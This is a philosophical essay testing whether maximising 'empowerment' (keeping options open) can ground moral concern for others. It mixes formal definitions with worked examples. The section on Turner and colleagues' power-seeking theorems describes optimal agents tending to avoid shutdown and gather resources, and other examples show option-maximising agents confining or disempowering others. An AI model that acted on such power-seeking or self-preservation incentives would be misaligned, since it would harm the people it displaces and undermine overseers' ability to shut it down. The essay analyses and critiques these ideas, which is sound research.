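# Empowerment as a basis for ethics: can maximising options ground concern for others?

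## The question and three ways of answering it

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive or, roughly, how many futures it can bring about at will. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed it as a motive for any creature or machine that has no particular task. Other researchers have since used it to guide how one agent should treat another, on the view that treating people well means keeping their options open. Whether this could serve as a basis for ethics depends on a question that moral philosophers would recognise: can concern for others rest on the value of having options, either one's own or theirs?

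A student leaves school with no idea what she wants to do. She keeps up her mathematics, saves some of her wages, renews her passport and stays on good terms with an aunt who has a spare room in Lisbon. These choices leave her able to do more things later, and some of them will probably be useful once she decides on something, such as nursing or a job abroad. Klyubin and colleagues advise the same approach in general: "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They write that if one does not know what to do, a good rule of thumb is to choose the actions that lead to more status, power, money and control.

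The first half of that slogan limits the rule to breaking ties when nothing else is at stake. In ethics, something else usually is at stake, such as a promise, a debt or somebody's pain. The later proposals therefore have to explain how a tie-breaking rule could become a rule for how to live with others.

### A motive without a goal

Suppose an agent can perform a hundred different actions but perceives the same result every time. In the terms of Klyubin and colleagues, it has no control over the world. If it can reliably force the world into two states that it can tell apart, it has two futures to choose from. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowerment as a combination of controllability and variety, and an agent needs both. A roulette player faces thirty-seven possible outcomes but controls none of them. A prisoner whose every appeal brings the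 same refusal has only one possible future, even though he knows exactly what his actions will do.

Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. The student who could move to Lisbon but stays at home loses no empowerment by staying, as long as the room remains available. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid predators, even without being told that they are bad.

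Engineers usually steer an adaptive system with a utility function, a formula that scores situations as better or worse, and they have to write a new one for each task and each body. Homeostasis, which keeps variables such as body temperature or blood sugar within bounds, partly solves this problem for living things. The mechanism is the same everywhere, but evolution had to select the variables separately for each lineage. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a function that would serve any species and that an individual could calculate without knowing everything about the world. They noticed that a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, that a person with money can take up more activities, and that Othello players should, other things equal, seek positions with more available moves. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) adds gang leadership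 and a steady internal sugar level as examples.

Psychologists call such drives intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for the satisfaction of doing it and not for a separate reward. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) takes this definition from the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci and lists what formal versions of such motives usually have in common. They don't depend on a task, the agent can compute them from its own perspective, and they carry over to very different bodies with little adjustment, producing different behaviour in each. The reliance on the agent's own perspective is awkward for ethics, because an agent that scores the world by how its actions affect its own perceptions encounters other beings only as parts of its surroundings, some of which respond to it and some of which get in its way.

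Some evidence suggests that people mind lacking control. Salge and Polani cite Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people suffer psychologically when their actions seem to have no effect or only a random one. They also cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith, in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. This supports the modest view that a person's options matter to her. Whether anyone else has a reason to care about them is a separate question that needs slightly more careful vocabulary.

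### Options, autonomy and welfare

An option is an outcome that an agent can bring about at will and can tell apart from the alternatives. The outcome need not be worth having. A hospital patient with a remote control that sets her bedside lamp to any of a thousand shades has far more options than a patient with three buttons that bring water, a painkiller and a nurse. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove more generally that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer controls that broadly influence things irrelevant to her goals over controls that would let her reach every goal she might have.

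Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct her life by her own aims and values. Exercising autonomy requires options, but one can increase while the other decreases. A monk who freely takes a vow of silence gives up many options without losing autonomy. A reader's comment under Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) describes the reverse case, in which someone gains options but loses autonomy. An artificial assistant spends Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and from Tuesday onwards she gathers resources more effectively for the rest of her life. The commenter could not see how an empowerment formula would distinguish this from the innocent case in which the assistant gathers the resources itself and gives them to her.

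Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. Philosophers disagree about whether it consists in the quality of experience, the satisfaction of desires, or goods such as friendship and knowledge that may benefit a person even when she does not want them. We can leave this disagreement open for most purposes, since severe pain counts against welfare on all the usual accounts.

To have moral concern for another being is to give it weight for its own sake, not only as a means. A farmer who feeds his horse only so that it can pull a plough shows no moral concern for it, however well he feeds it. If he keeps feeding it after it goes lame and expects nothing in return, he probably does show moral concern. A moral patient is a being that has a claim to such concern. It need not be able to recognise duties of its own. Most people think that everyone has duties towards a newborn, for example,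 even though the newborn has none.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who hope to base ethics on empowerment may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The motivational claim is that an agent seeking its own empowerment will come to care for others. This is a prediction about behaviour and motives, so an experiment or simulation could in principle provide evidence for or against it. It has some initial plausibility because, as Cannell observes, when an agent is among others, much of its ability to control the future depends on them, which gives an agent that wants control a reason to seek their good opinion. But the farmer had the same sort of reason to feed his horse. The claim is of moral interest only if the agent still cares about others after they stop being useful to it, or at least if its care doesn't depend on their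 usefulness at every step.

The rational claim is that anyone who values her own freedom is thereby committed to valuing the freedom of others. The claim makes no predictions about what happens to people who value only their own freedom. If it is true, such a person is inconsistent even if she never notices and nothing ever happens to her as a result, just like someone who accepts the premises of a proof but rejects its conclusion. Supporting the claim requires a philosophical argument, which no simulation could replace. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster left room for such an argument, because his ethical rule to increase the number of choices does not specify whose choices. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), he links the rule to a picture of the self as a participant in relations with others.

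The substitution claim is that caring for others consists in promoting their options. It assumes that someone has already decided to care, and addresses only what caring means in practice. Heitzig and Potham (2026) explicitly start from this position in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They take the duty to empower others from existing moral theory rather than deriving it from the concept of power, and note that one can defend it by appeal to consequences, as Amartya Sen does, to duty, as Thomas Hill does, or to virtue, as Martha Nussbaum does. They contribute a measure of what the duty requires, based on how likely people are to reach a wide range of possible goals.

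The substitution claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, which hardly anyone would deny, options are one of the things a caring person promotes. In the strong version, they are the only thing, so a helper who has done everything possible for someone's options has nothing left to do for her. Cannell comes close to the strong version when he writes that a safe artificial intelligence "simply needs to empower us", but he retreats from it in the comments, where he suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The "almost" in his title is an important qualification.

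His essay also shows how easily the three claims can be confused. Cannell describes two artificial agents with nearly the same design. Each predicts possible futures, estimates an agent's empowerment in each one and acts to raise it. The selfish agent bases the estimate on its own future states, while the altruistic agent uses the states of others. He adds that the altruistic agent follows a form of the Golden Rule, since it does for others what a far-sighted agent in their position would want from it. Switching from the first design to the second may well be a small engineering change, but it is the whole ethical difference between egoism and altruism, and the designer is the one who makes it. Nothing in the selfish agent's goal gives it a reason to accept the change, and the Golden Rule doesn't supply one, because here it only describes how the altruistic agent behaves.

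The same caution applies to demonstrations. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge describes a video-game companion that blocks a laser that would harm the human player but not the companion. The companion does this because its designers made the player's empowerment part of its goal. Its behaviour looks like care, but it is evidence, at most, for the substitution claim that promoting someone's options can resemble looking after them. It does not show whether an agent that began with only its own empowerment as a goal would have blocked the laser.

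### How the proposals developed

Between 2005 and 2017 the main proposals moved from the agent's own options to those of someone else. The principal steps were these:

- In 1973 von Foerster, in the lecture *On Constructing a Reality*, put forward the ethical imperative to act always so as to increase the number of choices.
- In 2005 Klyubin and colleagues gave the maxim of keeping one's options open a mathematical form and offered it as a universal drive for the agent whose options they are.
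- In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed that a robot should also look after the empowerment of its human partner, as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.
- In 2022 Cannell argued that an artificial intelligence which empowers humanity would not need a detailed model of human values.
- In 2025 Heitzig and Potham, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replaced the information-theoretic quantity with a measure of how many goals people can attain, and added up that power across a population with extra weight for those who have little.
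- In 2026 Heitzig and Potham derived a revised version of the measure largely from axioms, and Heitzig, with Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak, worked out how it relates to the original one.

### The helpless being

One case tests all of these proposals. A man lies in a hospice with two days to live. He is in severe pain, has no money and no relatives, and is too weak to call out. A night porter passing the door could fetch a nurse with morphine in a couple of minutes, and nobody will learn whether he did. The test is whether each proposal gives the porter a reason to fetch the nurse.

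The man is useless to the porter, so the porter has no reason of the farmer's kind to help him. He is also helpless, so he can't threaten the porter or bargain with him, and few options could be restored to him. But he is suffering, so he plainly still has something at stake. Any reason the porter still has to help him is one of moral concern.

Each of the three claims faces a different difficulty here. A defender of the motivational claim has to explain why the porter would come to care about someone who adds nothing to what the porter can do. Even a distaste for helplessness might not be enough. The reader who raised the brainwashing case under Cannell's essay also points out that a person can get rid of that feeling by helping, by thinking about something else, or by ceasing to count the sufferer among those who matter. A defender of the rational claim has to show that a commitment to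 the freedom of others extends to a man with almost no freedom left to exercise. A defender of the substitution claim has to express the relief of the man's pain as a gain in options, though the morphine may well make him drowsy and able to do less.

Someone who sees morality as a bargain among parties able to help or harm each other will object that the test begs the question, because on that view the porter owes the man nothing. The view is coherent, and such a bargain may be well worth having. But it leaves out moral concern for others for their own sake, which is what empowerment would have to ground.

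Not every proposal on the list is this ambitious. Salge and Polani state that their heuristics are not a complete account of ethical robot behaviour, and they treat safety and compliance as secondary to the robot's job. A household robot could follow their rule to everyone's benefit and still have no reason, from that rule alone, to attend to someone in a hospice.

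## How empowerment is defined and calculated

A robot that follows such a rule needs a number for every situation it could bring about. The number comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure how much of a message gets through a noisy channel such as a telephone line. Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. Its actions are the signal, the world is the channel, and what it then senses is the signal it receives. The more of the original signal it can recover, the more control it has over what it perceives.

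### Actions as a signal

At each time step, the agent perceives something and acts. Its action changes the world, which determines what it perceives next. Influence is hard to isolate because perceptions also affect actions. A man who opens his umbrella whenever it rains will have it open when the streets are wet, but he has no influence over the streets. To exclude such correlations, empowerment is calculated as if the agent chose its actions freely, whatever it perceives. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

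This leaves a table of the probability of each later perception S′ given each action A, which information theorists call a channel.

Entropy, written H(S′), measures how uncertain an observer is about the perception before it occurs. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes, because three yes-or-no questions settle which of the eight it is. In general,

H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′).

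H(S′ | A) is the average uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows which action the agent took. Subtracting it gives the mutual information, the number of bits that the perception reveals about the action:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

The roulette player from the previous section shows why both terms matter. With thirty-seven equally likely numbers, H(S′) is about 5.2 bits. Knowing where the player put his chips does not reduce an observer's uncertainty about the winning number, so H(S′ | A) is also about 5.2 bits and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is also zero for the prisoner with only one possible future, because both terms are zero.

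Mutual information also depends on how often the agent takes each action, and this can hide options. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent takes all hundred equally often, it nearly always gets the first outcome, and the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Yet it could have either outcome whenever it liked. Empowerment therefore takes the largest mutual information that any mixture of actions would give:

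E = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions p(a).

Here the best mixture gives the hundredth action half the probability, and the result is 1 bit. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It depends on the agent's body and surroundings, not on how the agent usually acts.

With two outcomes, one can find the best mixture by inspection. For harder cases, researchers use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts from an even mixture and calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the mixture's average outcomes. It then shifts probability towards the actions with distinctive outcomes and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In the hundred-action case, one round is enough. Under the even mixture, the hundredth action's outcome occurs one time in a hundred, so the algorithm multiplies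 that action's weight by a hundred, while each of the other weights grows by about one per cent. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the hundredth action a probability of one half.

### With and without noise

If every action has one certain outcome, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S′), which occurs when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. An agent that can reach N distinguishable outcomes therefore has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. Four outcomes give 2 bits, eight give 3, and each further doubling adds one bit.

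Now suppose that an old lift has two buttons, up and down, and that each sends it the wrong way one time in ten. The best mixture presses both equally often, so that the two destinations are equally likely and H(S′) is 1 bit. But someone who knows which button the passenger pressed still can't be sure where she went:

H(S′ | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469.

Her empowerment is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so a failure rate of one in ten reduces it by nearly half. If each button failed half the time, she would have none. If the lift always went the wrong way, she would have 1 bit again, because each button would reliably determine the destination and the calculation does not depend on how the buttons are labelled.

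If the passenger habitually presses "up" nine times in ten, the mutual information between her presses and her destinations is only about 0.21 bits. This is her effective empowerment, which is calculated from the actions an agent tends to take, without the maximisation. It can never exceed empowerment proper, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as a lower bound. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls the original quantity potential empowerment and treats it as a measure of how good a state is. It treats effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) is from that state.

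Effective empowerment is easier to compute than the original quantity. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it to interpret a method for training an assistant that completes a person's text. Under certain assumptions, the assistant learns to write the predictable stretches, which would give the person little influence over what follows if she wrote them herself. Substituting effective empowerment for the original quantity is riskier in ethics. A woman who could live anywhere but never leaves her village, because she loves it, has no effective empowerment over where she lives, and neither does a woman under house arrest. The original quantity can differ between them because it includes the moves that the first woman could make but doesn't.

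### From a score to an action

The maximisation gives a situation a score. Salge and Polani stress that the agent does not act on the mixture of actions used to calculate this score. Instead, it predicts the situation that would follow each available action and calculates that situation's empowerment. It then takes the action that leads to the highest score, or the highest average score if the result is uncertain.

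In one example, an agent that maximises empowerment may prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff, where jumping is one more thing it could do. It won't jump, because at the bottom it would be broken or face a long climb back, and either way it could do less. If its movements are unreliable, it will keep slightly away from the edge, since it might fall by accident. This behaviour depends on the agent having an accurate model of what would happen if it went over the edge.

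The agent therefore collects options without needing to use them. It has a reason to use one only when doing so leads to a state with more options. If someone saved for thirty years on this principle, it would give them no reason to buy a house unless owning the house gave them more options than the savings did.

### Two people and a key

The following example applies the definition to two people, A and B, who live in a building of separate cells. There is no noise, each person perceives only her own position, and an outcome is the cell she is in at the end of a fixed period. B is in a locked room of four cells. A has the only key and can reach eight cells elsewhere. If A opens the door, B could reach sixteen cells, but she will settle in one of A's eight, and A will no longer be able to enter that cell.

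| | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | 8 cells, 3 bits | 4 cells, 2 bits |
| Door open | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 16 cells, 4 bits |

Opening the door lowers A's empowerment by 0.19 bits and raises B's by 2 bits. Empowerment is calculated here for each situation after A has decided, so A's present choice about the key adds nothing to either row. The case doesn't specify what B wants, whether she is in pain or why someone locked the door, because the calculation uses none of this.

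### What the early experiments found

In the first experiments, in 2005, Klyubin and colleagues placed a single agent on an unbounded grid. At each step it could move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it was. In five steps it could reach 61 cells from any starting point, so its empowerment was log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere. The researchers then added a box and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent could perceive it.

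| | Box that cannot move | Box that slides when pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent perceives the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| Agent does not perceive the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box blocks some of the agent's paths, while a sliding box adds possible outcomes because the agent can finish in the same cell with the box in different places. The figure of 7.79 bits corresponds to about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. An agent that cannot perceive the sliding box still pushes it but gains no empowerment from it.

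They also tried a ten-by-ten maze, in which the agent could reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it started. At ten steps, the cells with high empowerment tended to be those with a short average distance to all the others, so a short-range calculation reflected something about the whole maze. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, warn that this can't hold in general, because the world may be quite different just beyond the calculation's range.

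The 2008 paper also applied empowerment to a pole hinged to a cart. At each step the agent pushed the cart left or right, and it perceived only the angle of the pole. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over ten pushes and had the agent always move to the next state with the highest empowerment. The agent balanced the pole, though nobody had given it that task. Past a certain angle the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero. A pole leaning slightly while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the agent couldn't reach such a state by its own pushes.

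Jung and colleagues tested machines that were harder to control. One was a pendulum that hung down from a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. An agent that looked three actions ahead swung it back and forth until it stood upright, then kept it there. This was nearly the same as the best possible behaviour the researchers computed for an agent with exactly this goal. A simulated bicycle stayed up for twenty seconds from a wide range of starting angles. A two-part gymnast that could bend only at the hips swung itself into a handstand and held it, although the designers had added a balancing action built for the handstand to its two basic actions.

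In the simplest example, which is also the most suggestive for ethics, a taxi drives around a small grid where a passenger waits to be taken somewhere. The taxi's empowerment was higher near the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, near the destination. The passenger, like the sliding box, raised empowerment by being one more thing the agent could move, though an onlooker might think the taxi cared about getting people home.

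A rule that avoids loss of control will do well at the balancing tasks, because failing at them means losing control. A fallen bicycle, for example, goes nowhere whatever the rider does. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge that someone might want the pole to fall to the right, which their agent would never bring about. They reply that an upright pole is easy to drop to the right, whereas a fallen one will not get up again, so upright is the better position in which to wait for instructions. This seems correct, but it gives no reason to keep balancing the pole once the instructions have arrived.

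### How far ahead to look

The formula does not set a horizon, so whoever uses it must choose one. Salge and colleagues observe that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a closed room whose walls are just over a step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. At the opposite extreme, they consider a horizon of a hundred steps in the hundred-cell maze. The agent can then reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is about 6.64 bits wherever it stands, and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that no situation matters more to them than any other.

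Between these extremes, changing the horizon can reverse the ranking of two states. Jung and colleagues calculate empowerment in a world of three states and report it as an effective number of outcomes. The second state has more empowerment than the first when looking one step ahead (2 versus 1.71), but less when looking two steps ahead (2 versus 2.17). The 2008 paper gives the example of a predator that spends time and energy on a chase, which reduces its options over a short horizon but increases them over a longer one if it catches its prey.

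The same is true of B. Suppose her room is two cells by two, she can move one cell at a time, and she stands in the corner diagonally opposite the cell with the door. In two steps she can reach all four cells of the room but cannot get out. Her empowerment over a two-step horizon is therefore 2 bits whether the door is locked or open, so releasing her does not increase it.

Jung and colleagues report that they set the horizon, the length of each action and the amount of noise by trial and error, informally looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect on each machine. This qualifies the claim that the agents had no goal. The formula contained none, but people who knew what a pendulum should do picked settings that made it do so. That is acceptable in engineering, where one can see whether the pendulum is standing. In a moral dispute, the parties disagree about what the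 right result would be, so they can't use it to tune the horizon.

### Which perceptions count as different

In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv distinguish actions by the effects that the agent itself perceives. For example, turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different one if the feeling in the reader's hands counts as well. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives any effect, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to his empowerment.

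That rule leaves several choices open, including when to count the agent's perceptions. The original definition counts only what the agent perceives at the end of the horizon, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole path. On the open grid, five steps lead to 61 different final cells but 3,125 different paths, so the agent has 5.93 bits of empowerment by the first count and 11.61 by the second. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also let the agent adjust each action to what has happened so far, while the original definition has it fix the entire sequence in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this generalisation to Philippe Capdepuy. Heitzig and Potham instead count the goals a person could attain, so they must choose which goals to count rather than which perceptions.

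Empowerment also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes outcomes. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that remembered every action it had taken could tell all its histories apart, so its empowerment would be the same everywhere. In the pendulum experiments, the added noise determined how finely outcomes were distinguished. Too little noise made every tiny difference in angle count as a separate outcome, so nearly all states scored the maximum, while too much left the agent hardly able to tell its outcomes apart.

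Finally, empowerment depends on the knowledge used to calculate it. Imagine a hotel where the same switch position turns the light on in half the rooms and off in the other half. A guest who knows which kind of room she is in has 1 bit of control over the light. If she doesn't know, and calculates from the average over all the rooms, she has none. Similarly, if A unlocks the door without telling B, an observer who knows it is unlocked will calculate B's empowerment as 4 bits, while B's own calculation still gives 2.

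A's perceptions can even change which row of the table gives her more empowerment. So far A has perceived only her own position. Suppose she can also see B once B is out, and that B will settle in whichever of two cells A points to. For each of those two cells, A can finish in any of the seven others, which makes fourteen distinguishable outcomes, or 3.81 bits. A now has more empowerment with the door open than with it locked, because she can choose B's position as well as her own.

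## What an agent that maximises its own empowerment does to others

Whether A opens B's door depends only on A's own options, not on B's 2-bit gain. The motivational claim is that an agent like A will still come to care for others. Several simulations are relevant to this claim. In the first, the other agent is mostly a source of uncertainty.

### Strangers as noise

In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents heading towards each other on a flat surface. At each step the first agent could turn by up to 45 degrees before accelerating, and it perceived only its own position and speed. The second agent turned at random, moved in a straight line that the first could predict, or stayed fixed in place. For each starting position, they ran 625 sequences of four moves ten times each and calculated how much control the first agent had over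 where it ended up.

Being on a collision course with the random mover substantially reduced the first agent's empowerment, since the same four moves might take it safely past or send it bouncing off. The predictable agent reduced the first agent's empowerment much less, although it still blocked some paths. The researchers then had the first agent always choose the move that led to the highest empowerment. Only three of the plotted paths ended in a collision with the random mover, while most ended in a collision with the predictable one.

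The agent kept away from the stranger it couldn't predict but ran into the one it could, so the avoidance isn't evidence of courtesy. Among such agents, a person who moved predictably would fare worse than one who moved erratically. Collisions in this world did no damage, and Salge and colleagues note that the agent would avoid all of them if they could break its motors. Damage to the other agent's motors would affect the calculation only if it limited what the first agent could do. In some positions where the two already overlapped, the other agent acted like a spring, and the extra speed let the first agent reach more places.

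Salge and colleagues suggest that getting to know someone may increase an agent's empowerment over a longer horizon. On a crowded Oxford Street, an agent that had learned how a particular person moves could pass close to her with less risk of a collision. This is a reason to take an interest in people, but not necessarily to care about their welfare. An agent driven by empowerment alone may also never explore enough to learn about them. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), simulated agents of this kind in predictable surroundings got stuck in a "comfort zone" near their starting point or far from walls and lava, and stopped exploring.

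### The companion that fled

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game in which characters can shoot one another. The companion's score weighted the player's empowerment at 0.5, its own at 0.2 and transfer empowerment at 0.3. Transfer empowerment is the channel capacity from the companion's actions to the player's perceptions, and including it kept the companion close enough to be useful.

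Because the score included the companion's own empowerment, the companion might "flee" from the player it was there to protect. It could not predict the player's actions, so it treated all possible ones as equally likely, including shooting the companion. A dead companion has no empowerment, so positions in the player's line of fire scored badly.

Guckelsberger and colleagues solved this with a mechanism they call trust. Before the companion calculates its expected empowerment, a correction removes any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider some such coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. But the designers supplied the assumption that the player is friendly, rather than the companion learning it from experience, and a companion that assumed this of a hostile player would stay in his line of fire. The assumption also only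 makes the companion treat the player as safe to be near, without making it value him.

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment could also protect itself from an armed player by shooting first, which would remove the danger permanently. The companion had a strong reason not to, since killing the player would have eliminated the most heavily weighted part of its score. Without that part, the agent would have a reason not to shoot only if the player's death reduced its own empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues report that with no weight on the player's empowerment, and no overlap between what the two characters perceive, the companion would not "care" about the player. If it maximised only its own empowerment, it would go to the centre of the room and avoid the corridors, where it has fewer ways to move.

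It would be unfair to call this hostility. In *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Julian Togelius tried to make enemies more believable by having them choose actions that raised their own empowerment and lowered the player's. They had to add the aim of lowering the player's empowerment to the enemies' goal, just as they had added helpfulness to the companion's.

### Subordinates and rivals

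Other agents can also be useful. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives an animal's will to dominate its pack as an example of behaviour that empowerment can explain. This is plausible because a wolf that leads others can bring about things that a lone wolf cannot. It also suggests that A has a reason to leave B free only while she obeys. With the door open, A has 3.81 bits of empowerment as long as B goes where A points. If B stops obeying, A's empowerment falls to 2.81 bits, and A then has a reason to lock her up again, because that would restore it to 3.

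Two agents that want to control the same thing can come into conflict without any ill will. Suppose Ruth and Omar share an office with a heater that has eight settings, and each perceives only how warm the room ends up. If Ruth has the only remote control, she has 3 bits of empowerment and Omar has none. If they agree that she picks one of four temperature ranges and he picks the warmer or cooler half of it, she has 2 bits and he has 1, so he gains the bit she loses. Now suppose each has a remote, both keep pressing all eight settings equally often, and chance decides whose press comes last. Each then has only about 0.78 bits, because half the time the other person sets the temperature. Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues studied this kind of limit in 2012, for agents that act through a shared channel. If Ruth maximises her own empowerment, she has a reason to hide Omar's remote, because sole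 control gives her 3 bits and the agreement gives her only 2.

In the original case of the key, where B does not take directions, an A who maximises her own empowerment leaves B locked in to avoid losing 0.19 bits. She would do the same to avoid losing a thousandth of a bit, however much B stood to gain. Most people would accept such a small loss and open the door, because they have other motives. If A lost nothing by opening it, her rule would allow her to do so but give her no reason to. Her arithmetic is correct. Whether she is nevertheless inconsistent, as the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued, is a separate question.

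### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a set of theorems that count against the idea that agents with more ordinary goals than empowerment would have less interest in power. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and acts optimally for some reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

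They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s by acting optimally for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over it. E averages over a range of reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Unlike empowerment, this measure needs no fixed horizon. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even.

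In one example, a corridor forks into a left branch that leads to one room and a right branch that leads to a choice of two. The agent must stay permanently in whichever room it enters. If the rooms' rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the long run matters, the left branch has a POWER of 1/2 and the right branch has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards.

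Suppose instead that the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. In four of the six possible arrangements, the best room is on the right. The general proof also rearranges rewards. If a reward function makes the left branch best, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes the right branch best. So among all the rearrangements of any set of rewards, the branch with more options is best at least as often as the other. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

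Being shut down or killed resembles the left branch, since it leads to a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in many other states instead, staying alive is optimal under most reward functions, at least when the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where the result holds even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

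The result is not true by definition, because in one environment described by Turner and colleagues, an action leads to greater POWER than its alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only one third. The theorems apply only to optimal behaviour in environments with particular symmetries, and real agents are rarely optimal. "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but upbringing, evolution or a careful designer might make some goals far more likely than others.

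The theorems show very little about conflict because they describe one agent, with anyone else included in the rules that determine which state follows which. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, but they add that they do not yet formally understand when or why such agents disempower anyone. The step from seeking power to harming others requires a further premise about scarcity, which holds for Ruth and Omar's heater but not for someone who learns to read.

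Seeking power is also compatible with every degree of concern for others. A doctor who wants to rid a country of malaria has as much use for money and influence as a man who wants a bigger yacht. Cannell concludes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that we may be unable to tell altruistic and selfish artificial agents apart by what they say and do. But the doctor eventually uses her influence to provide mosquito nets, while an agent that wants power for its own sake has no such use for it. For the motivational claim to hold, that agent would have to come to care about others.

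### Helping those who can repay or retaliate

The best reply on its behalf is that agents who each seek their own empowerment can all gain by agreeing to limits. Ruth and Omar each have 0.78 bits while they fight over the heater, so an agreement that gives her 2 bits and him 1 is better for both. Thomas Hobbes argued more generally in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are close enough to equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so each has reason to give up some freedom if others do the same.

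Once Omar has kept his side of such an agreement, Ruth might gain by breaking hers. David Gauthier tried to solve this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that people can partly tell who is disposed to keep agreements, and that they prefer to deal with those who are. Someone trustworthy therefore receives offers that a cheat never gets, which add to her options, and she can do better overall even though she passes up some chances to cheat.

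Maximising her own empowerment can give A a reason to unlock B's door. If B is able and willing to open two further cells for A in return, A will have nine cells to choose from, or 3.17 bits, which is more than the 3 bits she has now. A might also free B because B will get out one day anyway and could bear a grudge. Agents who maximise only their own empowerment can therefore trade, keep promises and leave one another in peace.

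But the argument gives the hospice porter no reason to fetch the nurse, because the dying man cannot repay him or retaliate, and the porter's reputation is safe whatever he does.

A defender could argue that the porter has reason to support an institution that looks after the helpless as a form of insurance, because he may lie in a hospice himself one day. But this only gives him a reason to keep the institution going, and ignoring one man tonight won't endanger it. Insurance also doesn't explain what anyone owes to people who have been severely disabled from birth, since the rest of us already know we will never be in their position.

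Gauthier's point about dispositions gives the defender a better reply. Perhaps the porter cannot be kind only when it benefits him, because people would see through him, so the surest way to seem kind is to become kind. He would then help the dying man too, and his help might be sincere, since pursuing his own advantage could have made him care about others. This may well be how some people become decent. But the argument depends on how bad the porter is at pretending. If he could reliably tell when nobody was watching, he would have more options by helping only when it benefited him, even though the man would be in just as much pain.

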